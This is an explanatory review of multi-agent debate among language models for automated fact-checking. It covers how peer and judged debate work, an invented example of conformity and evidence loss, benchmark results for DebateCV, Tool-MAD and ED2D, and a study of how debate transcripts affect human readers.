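# How fact-checking by several language models goes wrong over multiple rounds

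## How do language models check a claim together?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether the available evidence supports a factual claim. Recent systems rely on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to reply to the text they receive. Some systems give the same claim to several of them. Each running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation, is called an *agent*. The agents exchange messages over several *rounds*, and in each round every agent writes one message after seeing what came before.

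Research papers usually call this "multi-agent debate", but the name covers two procedures that developed separately. In *peer debate*, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In *judged debate*, two agents argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. A separate *judge*, either a person or a model, then decides.

### From claim to verdict

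Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. In detection, the system picks out statements worth checking that evidence could settle. In retrieval, it searches an encyclopedia, a database or the open web for documents that bear on the claim. In verification, the system weighs those documents and produces a verdict, with a short written justification of how the evidence supports it. Debate between agents mostly happens during verification.

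Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, assembled 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and had annotators give each claim one of four verdicts:

- *Supported*: the evidence bears the claim out.
- *Refuted*: the evidence contradicts it.
- *Not enough evidence*: the evidence cannot settle the matter.
- *Conflicting evidence* (in full, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking"): the sources disagree, or the claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out important context.

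Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because many systems never assess whether the evidence itself is reliable. Annotators also don't always agree on which label fits. When a second set of annotators reviewed 100 of the AVeriTeC claims, their agreement with the first set was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Journalists tend to pick false claims to check, so 62 per cent of the test claims are refuted. Only 6.3 per cent fall under conflicting evidence, so a system that never recognised a cherry-picked figure could still score above 90 per cent.

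Cherry-picking often depends on what exactly a claim is about. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of formal methods in fact-checking, that automated systems may work out what a claim's words refer to without specifying the period, population and measure needed to check it. Checking "crime fell", for example, requires knowing which crimes are meant, who counted them and what period they are compared with.

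### Peer debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that most later work on peer debate copies or varies:

1. Each agent answers the question alone, with its reasoning.
2. The program pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, to use "as additional advice", and asks for an updated answer.
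3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree.
4. A vote, a consensus rule or a final model turns the last answers into one verdict.

With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, the method got 81.8 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems right, against 67.0 per cent for a single agent. Du and colleagues also tested two alternatives that need less computation and remain the standard comparisons. *Majority vote*, which takes the answer most agents give when none has seen the others' answers, reached 69.0 per cent. *Self-correction*, in which an agent reconsiders its own answer without seeing anyone else's, reached 72.1 per cent.

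The method is meant to work partly because agents make different mistakes. Du and colleagues compare it to writing a biography from several sources, where a fact that appears in all of them deserves more trust. Suppose five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Then at least three of the five are right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all fail on the same claims, though, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single agent. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a majority vote corrects errors only when voters fail independently. Copies of one model can be expected to fail on the same claims, and switching to different models does not remove the problem. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), where models had to determine the outcomes of events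 people had bet on, the errors of different models correlated at 0.53 to 0.69.

In a discussion, unlike a vote, an agent may correct a flaw in its own reasoning after seeing a better argument. Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. They also found that their agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

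### Judged debate

Judged debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

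The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a very large limit, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and if her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too. Bob names that half, Alice has to split it in turn, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty steps.

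In an idealised mathematical model of debate, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, if the debaters are perfect. If the judge instead checks one agent's answer without an opponent, it can settle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

Irving and colleagues say that whether their central claim holds for people and real topics is an empirical question. The prime-number debate works because the dispute splits into pieces and the judge can check the last one. Many disputes about the world do not split so neatly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of choosing between two immigration policies, where a misleading argument may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. The original proposal also had judges vote automatically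 against any debater they caught lying, a rule that depends on the judge noticing the lie. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), this rule makes honesty the best strategy if lies are easier to refute.

Experimenters measure what the opponent adds by comparing judged debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer before the judge, unopposed. Consultancy looks worse than it needs to if the experimenter makes the consultant defend an answer it would not have given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use "open consultancy", where the consultant argues for its own answer. In their debates, a proposer defends the answer it produced and a critic chooses whether to agree.

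Researchers have since applied judged debate to fact-checking. In DebateCV, a system that He, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Debating Truth*, one agent argues for the claim, another argues against it, and a moderator decides.

### What the designer has to settle

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most designs follow a narrow pattern, more by convention than because anyone had compared the options. These design choices affect which failures a system is vulnerable to.

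Groups are usually small. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested three, five and seven agents over up to five rounds, using odd numbers to avoid tied votes. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 81.5 per cent ran all the agents in a debate on the same model and 27.8 per cent mixed models. These figures overlap because some studies tried both.

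Debate procedures differ in which answers each agent sees and when it sees them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write agent *i*'s answer in round *t* as *D*(*x*; *R*), where *x* is the question and *R* is the set of answers from the previous round that the agent can see. *R* may contain everyone's answers or only those of a few neighbours. In another arrangement, a central agent collects all the answers and writes the update. With no rounds of discussion, the procedure reduces to a majority vote. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) distinguishes agents that answer simultaneously from agents that answer in turn. When they take turns, the second speaker already knows what the first one said, so the first speaker may influence the rest of the round.

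Designers can assign sides or let agents choose them. Assigned sides guarantee disagreement, but some agent must then defend a position that the evidence may not favour. Finally, designers choose how the discussion ends. A consensus rule stops it once enough agents agree. Alternatively, a judge can decide based on the arguments, or the agents can vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) covers voting by ranking the answers, approving several of them, or spreading up to 25 points among them.

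### An invented example

The following case is invented. Five agents, A to E, check the claim "Crime in the city fell by 30 per cent last year". Each has searched separately. The 30 per cent figure is genuine, but it comes from a police table that counts only burglaries, and only agent E has opened that table. The right verdict is taken to be *conflicting evidence*, in its cherry-picking sense. (One could argue for *not enough evidence*, since a burglary figure leaves total crime open. *Supported* is wrong either way.)

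| Agent | What its search found | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | City press release: crime down 30 per cent | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| B | Newspaper report repeating the release | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| C | Another newspaper report repeating it | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| D | No figure for last year | Not enough evidence | Supported | Supported |
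| E | Police table, with a note that it counts only burglaries | Conflicting evidence | Conflicting evidence | Supported |

In round 1 the agents answer alone, and a majority vote would already return the wrong verdict. The three agents that gave this verdict share one error because the newspapers copied the press release, even though they look like three separate sources.

In round 2, each agent reads the other agents' messages. D sees that three of them answered *supported* and switches to that answer. This is *conformity* if D switched because the others held that answer and would have kept its own had it reconsidered alone. But A's message also contains a figure that D lacked, so D may have switched because it learned something, and the switch would look the same. E keeps its position but shortens its message from "the table counts only burglaries" to "the figure may not cover everything".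 This is how *evidence loss* begins, in which a fact that an agent stated at the start drops out of later rounds. An agent that reads only the latest messages can no longer learn that the table counts only burglaries, and Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates their models tended to attend only to the most recent messages.

In round 3, A writes a fluent paragraph arguing that police figures are the official measure of crime and that three independent sources confirm the drop. A doesn't answer E's point, and the sources are not independent, but E gives way. All five now agree, and a system with a consensus rule stops here. The group has reached *premature consensus*, agreeing before anyone but E had checked the claim against the table. The published justification cites a press release and two newspapers and does not mention burglary.

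If A had opened the table in round 2, the other agents might have adopted E's caveat instead of gradually dropping it. In a judged debate, the agent arguing for *conflicting evidence* could quote the note, and a judge who can see the table could settle the dispute quickly. A judge who sees only the two speeches might well prefer an opponent who smoothly replies that burglary is the accepted indicator of crime in general.

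### Why final accuracy is not enough

In the example, the vote is wrong both before and after the discussion. Comparing its accuracy before and after would therefore show no effect, even though the discussion led the only model that was right to change its answer.

Tracking individual answers shows changes that average accuracy can hide. From one round to the next, an agent can stay correct, switch from correct to wrong (a *harmful change*, as E did), switch from wrong to correct (a *beneficial change*), or stay wrong. An agent that stays wrong may still change its answer, as D did. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measure the share *v* of correct answers that agents abandon in the next round and the share *r* of wrong answers that they correct. If average accuracy is *a* in one round, it is *a*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *a*)*r* in the next. With *a* = 60 per cent, *v* = 20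 per cent and *r* = 30 per cent, average accuracy stays at 48 + 12 = 60 per cent, even though 24 per cent of the agents have switched between correct and wrong.

A fair test also has to separate the effect of discussion from other causes of improvement. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compares the result of each debate with a majority vote that the same agents took before talking. This accounts for the benefit of having several agents, but not the benefit of a second attempt. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds self-correction as a control. In that study, five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. One round of reading the other agents' reasoning raised the accuracy of the group's vote from 76.22 to 77.35 per cent, but self-correction also produced 77.35 per cent. Compared with self-correction, reading the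 other agents' reasoning made 107 group answers newly right and 107 newly wrong, changes that an accuracy table alone would not show. The exact tie is partly luck, and exam questions are not claims with documents attached.

Debate can raise accuracy while making the group more misleading. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate among three agents was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the three models tested, while all three agents more often agreed on the same wrong answer. Anyone who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability is more likely to trust those wrong answers.

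Another measure, *oracle accuracy*, is the share of questions on which at least one agent gave the correct answer, whatever the group finally chose. Round 1 of the burglary case counts as a success on this measure because E is right, even though the group's vote is wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the gap between oracle accuracy and group accuracy as correct knowledge that the group discarded. That interpretation needs some care with verdict labels, because guessing inflates oracle accuracy. If five agents picked at random among four verdicts, at least one would be right 76 per cent of the time.

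## How accurate are debating models on real claims?

Debate systems that use retrieved evidence have correctly judged about 60 to 80 per cent of the real claims in their tests. Three of them, DebateCV, Tool-MAD and ED2D, differ in which part of the system searches for evidence, when it searches and which part decides the verdict. Their published comparisons also roughly show how much the debate itself adds to accuracy.

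### How the three systems work

In DebateCV, built by He and colleagues, two opposing debaters work from the same documents. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments and decides whether another round would add anything. If the debaters only repeat themselves, or the debate runs past three rounds, the moderator picks one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts.

One test claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. A single model found some sources mentioning 27 October and answered *conflicting evidence*. In the debate, the negative side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, which was the 27th. The moderator rejected that reading and correctly answered *supported*.

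Without training, though, the moderator chose *conflicting evidence* too often. He and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1, a small open model, and it wrongly gave that verdict on 26.2 per cent of the claims that belonged under another, compared with 12.6 per cent for the same model working alone. They then ran debates on 3,068 claims whose verdicts they already knew. The moderator was right on 2,148 of these, and they trained it to reproduce those responses. For the other 920, another model wrote a justification for the correct verdict, and they trained the moderator to favour that response over its original one. After training, that error rate fell to 1.5 per cent. However, the model that wrote the corrections was given the correct verdict first, so the moderator may also have learned to justify verdicts that the debate had not established.

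DebateCV fixes the documents before the debate starts. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents search during the debate. One searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web.

1. Each agent writes a query, reads the top three documents and answers that the claim is supported, that it is refuted or that there is not enough information.
2. Each agent reads the other's answer, rewrites its own query, searches again and gives a new answer.
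3. The debate stops once the agents agree and both answers pass two automatic checks.
4. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides from the transcript and the check scores.

The first check, *faithfulness*, splits an answer into statements and measures what share of them the retrieved documents support. The threshold is 0.7, so an answer with support for three of its four statements passes. The second, *answer relevance*, has a model guess which questions the answer might be responding to, then measures how closely they resemble the original claim. An answer that faithfully repeats an unreliable web page can pass both checks.

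Rewriting the query can turn up a fact that the first search missed. When the agents checked a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in, their first search found only single-season figures, so they answered that there was not enough information. A new query for "total career RBIs" returned the number they needed, 1,860.

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ED2D, a system that is closer to a formal debate. One team of four agents must argue that the claim is true, and another team of four must argue that it is false. They go through opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements, and then a panel of judges gives the verdict. During the free debate, the system picks up to five names or concepts from the claim, looks them up on Wikipedia and labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. After each stage, it compresses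 the discussion into a summary that all the agents share, which saves space but can lose evidence.

The judges divide seven points between the teams on each of five criteria: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethical considerations. Because seven is odd, the teams can't tie on any criterion. A team can win points for clarity without its case being any truer. The final verdict is either true or false, so ED2D would have to label the burglary claim from the previous section as one or the other.

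### How much comes from retrieval and how much from debate?

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 claims from AVeriTeC and 200 from each of three other collections, while He and colleagues tested DebateCV on 500 AVeriTeC claims. Han and colleagues assembled Snopes25 from 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed between January and June 2025. Of these, 252 were false and 196 true. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, and its DebateCV figures are from before training. The three columns are not directly comparable, because the claims, models and available verdicts differ.

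| Method | DebateCV, AVeriTeC (GPT-4o) | Tool-MAD, AVeriTeC (GPT-4o-mini) | ED2D, Snopes25 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest verdict every time | about 60 | about 60 | 56.3 |
| One model, no evidence | 34.4 | 33.0 | 60.0 |
| One model with retrieval | 52.2 | 24.0 | 69.4 |
| Simple debate, no evidence | 41.6 | 36.0 | 68.5 |
| Simple debate with retrieval | 57.4 | 58.5 | 70.7 |
| Full system, if different | – | 62.0 | 77.9 |

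In the DebateCV column, retrieval raised the single model's score by 17.8 points, and debate added 5.2 more. Better documents helped more. When He and colleagues supplied the evidence that AVeriTeC's human annotators had used, the single model scored 64.2 per cent and the debate 75.8. Debate therefore added 11.6 points with good evidence, and less than half that with the documents an automatic search found. DebateCV's debaters ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and only the moderator used GPT-4o.

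Training made a much larger difference than debate. Llama 3.1 alone got 45.6 per cent right with retrieved evidence. The same model reached 70.2 after training on verdicts, with no debate at all, and DebateCV with its trained moderator reached 72.0. He and colleagues report that this last gain of 1.8 points is statistically significant, but it amounts to nine claims out of 500. They also calculated a stricter score that counts a correct verdict only when the retrieved evidence resembles what the annotators found. DebateCV scored 54.4 on that measure, so about a quarter of its correct verdicts came without evidence that met the standard. (The comparison relies on similar wording, so it may miss good evidence phrased differently.)

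For Tool-MAD, the averages over all four collections are more informative than the AVeriTeC result alone. GPT-4o-mini averaged 47.0 per cent by itself, 52.9 in a debate without search and 68.0 in a debate over documents retrieved beforehand, while Tool-MAD averaged 71.0. Retrieval therefore accounts for about 15 of the 24 percentage points gained, debate without evidence for about six, and Tool-MAD's own additions for three.

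Query rewriting, the system's most distinctive feature, contributed little of that gain. It added at most 2.5 points, and on AVeriTeC it added one point, or two claims out of 200. Giving the agents different tools mattered more. On AVeriTeC, two agents with the same tool scored 55.5 or 56.5 per cent, while a pair with different tools scored 62.0. Different sources seem to have helped more than the exchange between the agents, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test a single model reading the results of both searches. Their single agent with retrieval had only the Wikipedia collection, and on AVeriTeC it did worse than the same model without retrieval. With only 200 claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 62.0 score runs from 56 to 69, which includes the 58.5 scored by the debate over fixed documents.

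ED2D looks like the best case for debate, because its five-stage format appears to have contributed more than the documents it retrieved. The format reached 74.1 per cent without evidence, and retrieval raised that to 77.9. A simple debate between two agents added only 1.3 points to the score of a single model with evidence.

But another baseline makes that result less impressive. Han and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify claims as true or false. Without retrieval or debate, it scored 75.3 per cent, getting about 12 fewer claims right than ED2D. The wording or topics of Snopes claims may be strong clues to their verdicts. The AVeriTeC scores need similar caution. Always answering *refuted* would beat untrained DebateCV on retrieved evidence and come close to Tool-MAD, so an accuracy of 57 or 62 per cent means little on that collection.

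### Did the baselines get equal computing effort?

ED2D runs eight debaters and a panel of judges through five stages, while its simple-debate baseline has two agents, four turns and one judge. Han and colleagues did not compare ED2D with a majority vote that used as many model calls, and Jeong and colleagues did not make that comparison for Tool-MAD. Part of each system's gain may therefore come from calling the model more often.

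He and colleagues did include a vote among three copies of GPT-4o. The vote used about 6,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per claim, compared with 8,900 for the debate and 1,200 for a single model. With retrieved evidence, the vote scored 54.4 per cent and the debate 57.4, a modest advantage for about a third more text. Two agents that cooperated instead of taking opposite sides scored 57.0, so assigning opposite sides produced two more correct verdicts out of 500.

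Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, made a closer comparison by removing the search step. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, they gave every method the same mix of the human annotators' evidence and passages about other claims. The sample contained fewer refuted claims than usual, so giving the same answer for every claim would have scored only 35 per cent.

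One study compared three methods using the same small model, Qwen 3.5 9B: a single call, a vote of five calls, and a procedure called a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger separately quote passages that bear on the claim, and a program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without being told what it was meant to prove. The program derives a verdict from the remaining findings, or abstains.

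| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One call, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal lost because it abstained on 132 claims. When it did reach a verdict, it was right 78 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the single call. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it gave one, and the single call's where it abstained, did as well as the vote at a slightly higher cost. The Tribunal's advocate and challenger never answer each other, so the experiment tests separate roles and checked quotations but not rebuttal.

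Pavlíček and colleagues also measured how unstable a single answer is. The vote of five only repeated the single call's question with the passages in a new order, yet 8 per cent of claims switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A gap of one or two points between systems that each ran once is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

### Do more rounds help?

Jeong and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds in Tool-MAD and measured its accuracy on 200 claims from FEVER, a collection written from Wikipedia. Accuracy was lowest after one round, rose until the third and fell slightly at the fourth. They suggest that long debates encourage speculation or amplify earlier mistakes, but they did not test either explanation, and so small a drop on 200 claims could be chance. The earlier rise is also hard to attribute to discussion alone, because each new round includes a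 new search. They chose a limit of three rounds partly because it scored best on FEVER, which is also one of the collections on which they report the system's accuracy.

DebateCV shows a similar pattern for a different reason. Its untrained moderator reached most of its correct verdicts in the first round and was wrong more often in longer debates. But the moderator decides when to stop, so difficult claims tend to get more rounds, and one would expect a high error rate in long debates even if the extra rounds did no harm. After training, the moderator was more accurate at every debate length.

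### Have newer models overtaken these scores?

The three systems ran on models released in 2024, and models from early 2026 do far better on real claims without any debate. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that adds 1,000 claims every quarter, many with images or videos. Half are misleading claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed, and almost all the rest are corrected versions that models wrote. The models being tested had to decide whether each claim from the first quarter of 2026 was acceptable as presented, compromised or impossible to settle.

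With web search, GPT-4o got 59.6 per cent right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got 90.5. These figures can't be compared with the AVeriTeC or Snopes25 scores, because the claims and verdicts differ. But the newer models beat GPT-4o by about 30 points on the same claims, which is more than any gain from debate in the earlier experiments.

A more elaborate procedure can also make a strong model less accurate. Rothermel and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside two specialised fact-checking systems, DEFAME and LOKI. Its accuracy fell slightly to 88.3 per cent with DEFAME and sharply to 52.0 per cent with LOKI. Neither result measures the effect of debate, and it remains unclear what debate would add to a model that already gets nine claims in ten right.

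*VeriTaS* also gives reason to distrust accuracy measured on older claim sets. Without search, the models made markedly more errors on claims published after their training data ended, which suggests that their accuracy on earlier claims comes partly from having seen those claims and verdicts in training. Many AVeriTeC claims date from 2020, well before GPT-4o's training data ended. Snopes25 avoids this problem for GPT-4o because it contains only claims that appeared after that date.

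Live search can also leak the answer, because a model may find the published fact-check. Rothermel and colleagues exclude pages that appeared after the claim. Jeong and colleagues describe no such filter for Tool-MAD's web search.

### What happens when people read the debate?

A fact-checking system also has to explain its verdict to someone. Han and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers and split them into two groups of 100. The first group saw claims on which ED2D had reached the same verdict as Snopes, and the second saw claims that ED2D had got wrong. Within each group, 25 people were assigned at random to each of four conditions:

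- the claim alone;
- the claim with ED2D's verdict, debate transcript and retrieved evidence;
- the claim with the Snopes article;
- the claim with both.

Each participant judged ten true and ten false claims and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Han and colleagues warned them beforehand that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed each claim, how willing they were to share it and how well it fitted their personal values. The table shows the percentage of claims they judged correctly.

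| What participants saw | ED2D right, false claims | ED2D right, true claims | ED2D wrong, false claims | ED2D wrong, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 63.6 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| ED2D | 80.4 | 81.2 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| Snopes | 85.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Both | 88.0 | 92.4 | 68.0 | 75.6 |

When ED2D was right, its explanations helped readers nearly as much as Snopes articles did. Han and colleagues call the two comparable, though Snopes readers were five to eight points more accurate. Belief in false claims fell from 3.46 with no explanation to 2.85 with ED2D and 2.77 with Snopes. Willingness to share them fell from 3.15 to 2.84 with ED2D and 2.55 with Snopes. For true claims, ED2D raised belief from 3.56 to 4.70 and willingness to share from 3.06 to 4.32, slightly smaller increases than with Snopes.

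When ED2D was wrong, people did worse than with no explanation. Belief in false claims rose from 3.80 to 4.44, and willingness to share them rose from 3.09 to 3.55. Belief in true claims fell from 4.28 to 2.95. Accuracy fell most for political and entertainment claims.

Showing people a correct Snopes article alongside the mistaken debate only partly undid the debate's harm. People who saw both judged 68.0 per cent of the false claims correctly, compared with 81.2 per cent for those who saw only the article. Those who saw both still did better than people who saw only the claim, so the article kept much of its effect.

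It isn't clear how much of this influence came from the debate. ED2D's readers saw its verdict as well as the transcript, and the study had no verdict-only condition. Some readers may have followed the verdict without weighing the arguments.

Some of the benefit carried over to new claims. Participants from the first group later judged ten more claims without explanations. Those who had earlier seen only the claims got 66.9 per cent right, and those who had read ED2D's debates got 75.9 per cent. The paper gives an overall score of 78.6 per cent for those who had read Snopes, but it also reports that they got 78.4 per cent of the true claims and 84.8 per cent of the false ones right, which averages 81.6.

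Han and colleagues report results separately for cases where ED2D was right and cases where it was wrong, but readers would see both. ED2D was right on 203 of the 252 false claims in Snopes25 and 146 of the 196 true ones. Weighting the experiment's results by those numbers gives a rough estimate for the whole set, though only 25 people saw each condition. Compared with showing the claim alone, showing ED2D's debate would raise readers' accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and showing the Snopes article would raise it by about 21. Showing the debate and the article together would also raise it by about 21, because the harm the debate does when ED2D is wrong cancels the benefit it adds when ED2D is right.

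## Does discussion beat independent answers and a vote?

When copies of one model have the same information, a majority vote of their first answers is usually about as accurate as discussion and takes much less computation. Discussion has done better when agents had to carry out specific checks or quote evidence word for word, but some of those tests gave it more computation than the alternatives.

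### Votes and debates on the same questions

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense. Five copies of a small model answered alone, then debated for two, three or five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote taken before any debate had an average accuracy of 76.9 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for the best debate arrangement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 per cent.

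Qwen's whole gap between the vote and the debate comes from 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate 76. Over the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and the debate 73.4. With Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead of the debate even without the arithmetic problems. With three GPT-4 agents, two rounds of debate changed accuracy by no more than one point on any of four sets.

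Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program reads the agents' answers. Choi and colleagues first tested both on school mathematics problems using the answer-reading rules from Du and colleagues' original debate experiments. Debate scored 75.3 per cent and the vote scored 67.0. When they then told every agent to write its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 per cent and the vote scored 94.0. The older rules had missed many correct answers, so some of the early evidence for debate may reflect tidier formatting.

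### Why reading other answers may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of belief. Each agent holds a number of counts for every possible answer, and an answer's share of the counts is the probability that the agent gives it. In each round, the agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding to them is a Bayesian update.)

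Suppose five identical agents each hold three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. Each agent then reads all five answers. On average three are correct, which gives the agent six counts out of ten, and its belief is still 0.6. A single debate can end higher or lower:

| Correct answers among the five | Probability (per cent) | Each agent's belief afterwards | Vote on the five answers |
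|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | wrong |
| 1 | 7.7 | 0.4 | wrong |
| 2 | 23.0 | 0.5 | wrong |
| 3 | 34.6 | 0.6 | right |
| 4 | 25.9 | 0.7 | right |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.8 | right |

The belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In general, if an agent with *S* counts and belief *p* reads *n* answers from agents whose average belief is *q*, its expected new belief is (*Sp* + *nq*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p* when *q* equals *p*. Choi and colleagues proved that under this condition debate neither raises nor lowers an agent's expected belief in the correct answer.

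A majority vote on the same five answers is right whenever at least three of them are. This happens 68.3 per cent of the time if each agent is right 60 per cent of the time. If each agent were right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote would be right less often than a single agent, at 31.7 per cent.

The theorem is about one agent's belief, but most debates end with another vote. In this example, if the agents answered again after reading each other's answers, their second vote would be right 66.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the first. If discussion raises each agent's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.7, the vote's accuracy rises by about 15 percentage points, but if it lowers that chance to 0.5, the vote's accuracy falls by about 18.

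Discussion can also weaken a vote by making the answers more alike. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on the vote's error rate. In this limit, *n* agents count as only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. At a correlation of 0.6, five agents count as about 1.5 independent ones.

### Which assumptions do the work?

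The belief-count model adds one count for each response, whether it is a proof or a guess. It also leaves out anything an agent might learn by rechecking its reasoning or opening another document. The theorem also assumes that the agents being read hold, on average, the same belief as the reader. This is always true when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when agents differ or read only some of the others.

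An agent with a belief of 0.6 that reads five answers from agents at 0.8, for instance, can expect to rise to 0.7. But the better-informed agents can expect their own beliefs to fall when they read the weaker agents' answers. Choi and colleagues show that if everyone reads everyone and all hold the same number of counts, the group's average belief stays a martingale even when individual beliefs differ. In the burglary example from the first section, E's knowledge of the police table would help the others, in total, only as much as their ignorance would hurt E.

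Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. Accuracy stayed nearly flat on most question sets. For example, Qwen stayed at about 80 per cent on medical questions. But on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell steadily from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent, which the theorem does not predict. The flat results are also weaker support for the theorem than they look, since agents that ignored each other would produce them too.

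### What could make discussion better than neutral?

Debate would help if agents kept correct answers and revised only wrong ones. Choi and colleagues simulated this by looking up the right answers and locking each agent's answer once it was correct. With locking, five rounds of debate scored 68.3 per cent on formal logic, compared with 50.0 per cent without it. A real system can't look up the answers, so they also tried locking any answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73 to 76 per cent, still slightly below the score from a vote taken before the debate.

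*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every answer counts equally and has agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewards them for matching that number to their accuracy and for reaching correct answers after reading other agents' confidence. If three of the five answers in the example are correct and those three count double, the agent's belief rises from 0.6 to 9/13, or about 0.69. If the two wrong answers count double instead, it falls to 0.5.

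Untrained models give little useful information about their confidence. When Bertalanič and Fortuna asked three small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, between 78.5 and 95.6 per cent of the scores were exactly 100. Scores for correct answers averaged only 1.6 to 4.6 points higher than scores for wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat ordinary debate and a majority vote on six sets of questions.

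They also suggest starting the debate with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct. This changes the models' starting answers but not how they update, so belief remains a martingale. Their proof assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed. But removing duplicates can erase the majority that a vote relies on. If six of ten sampled answers are correct and the other four are wrong in different ways, keeping the five distinct answers leaves one correct answer and four wrong ones.

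Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that assesses the reasoning in the discussion, instead of learning only how many others gave each answer. The agent adds counts to the answers based on this assessment. Suppose it has ten counts, five it already held and five from reading the others' answers, and its expected belief in the correct answer is 0.6. The assessment then adds five more counts. If four of them go to the correct answer, expected belief rises to 10/15, or 0.67. If only two do, it falls to 8/15, or 0.53. Even an agent that assesses reasoning well gains less each round, because the same number of new counts is added to a larger total.

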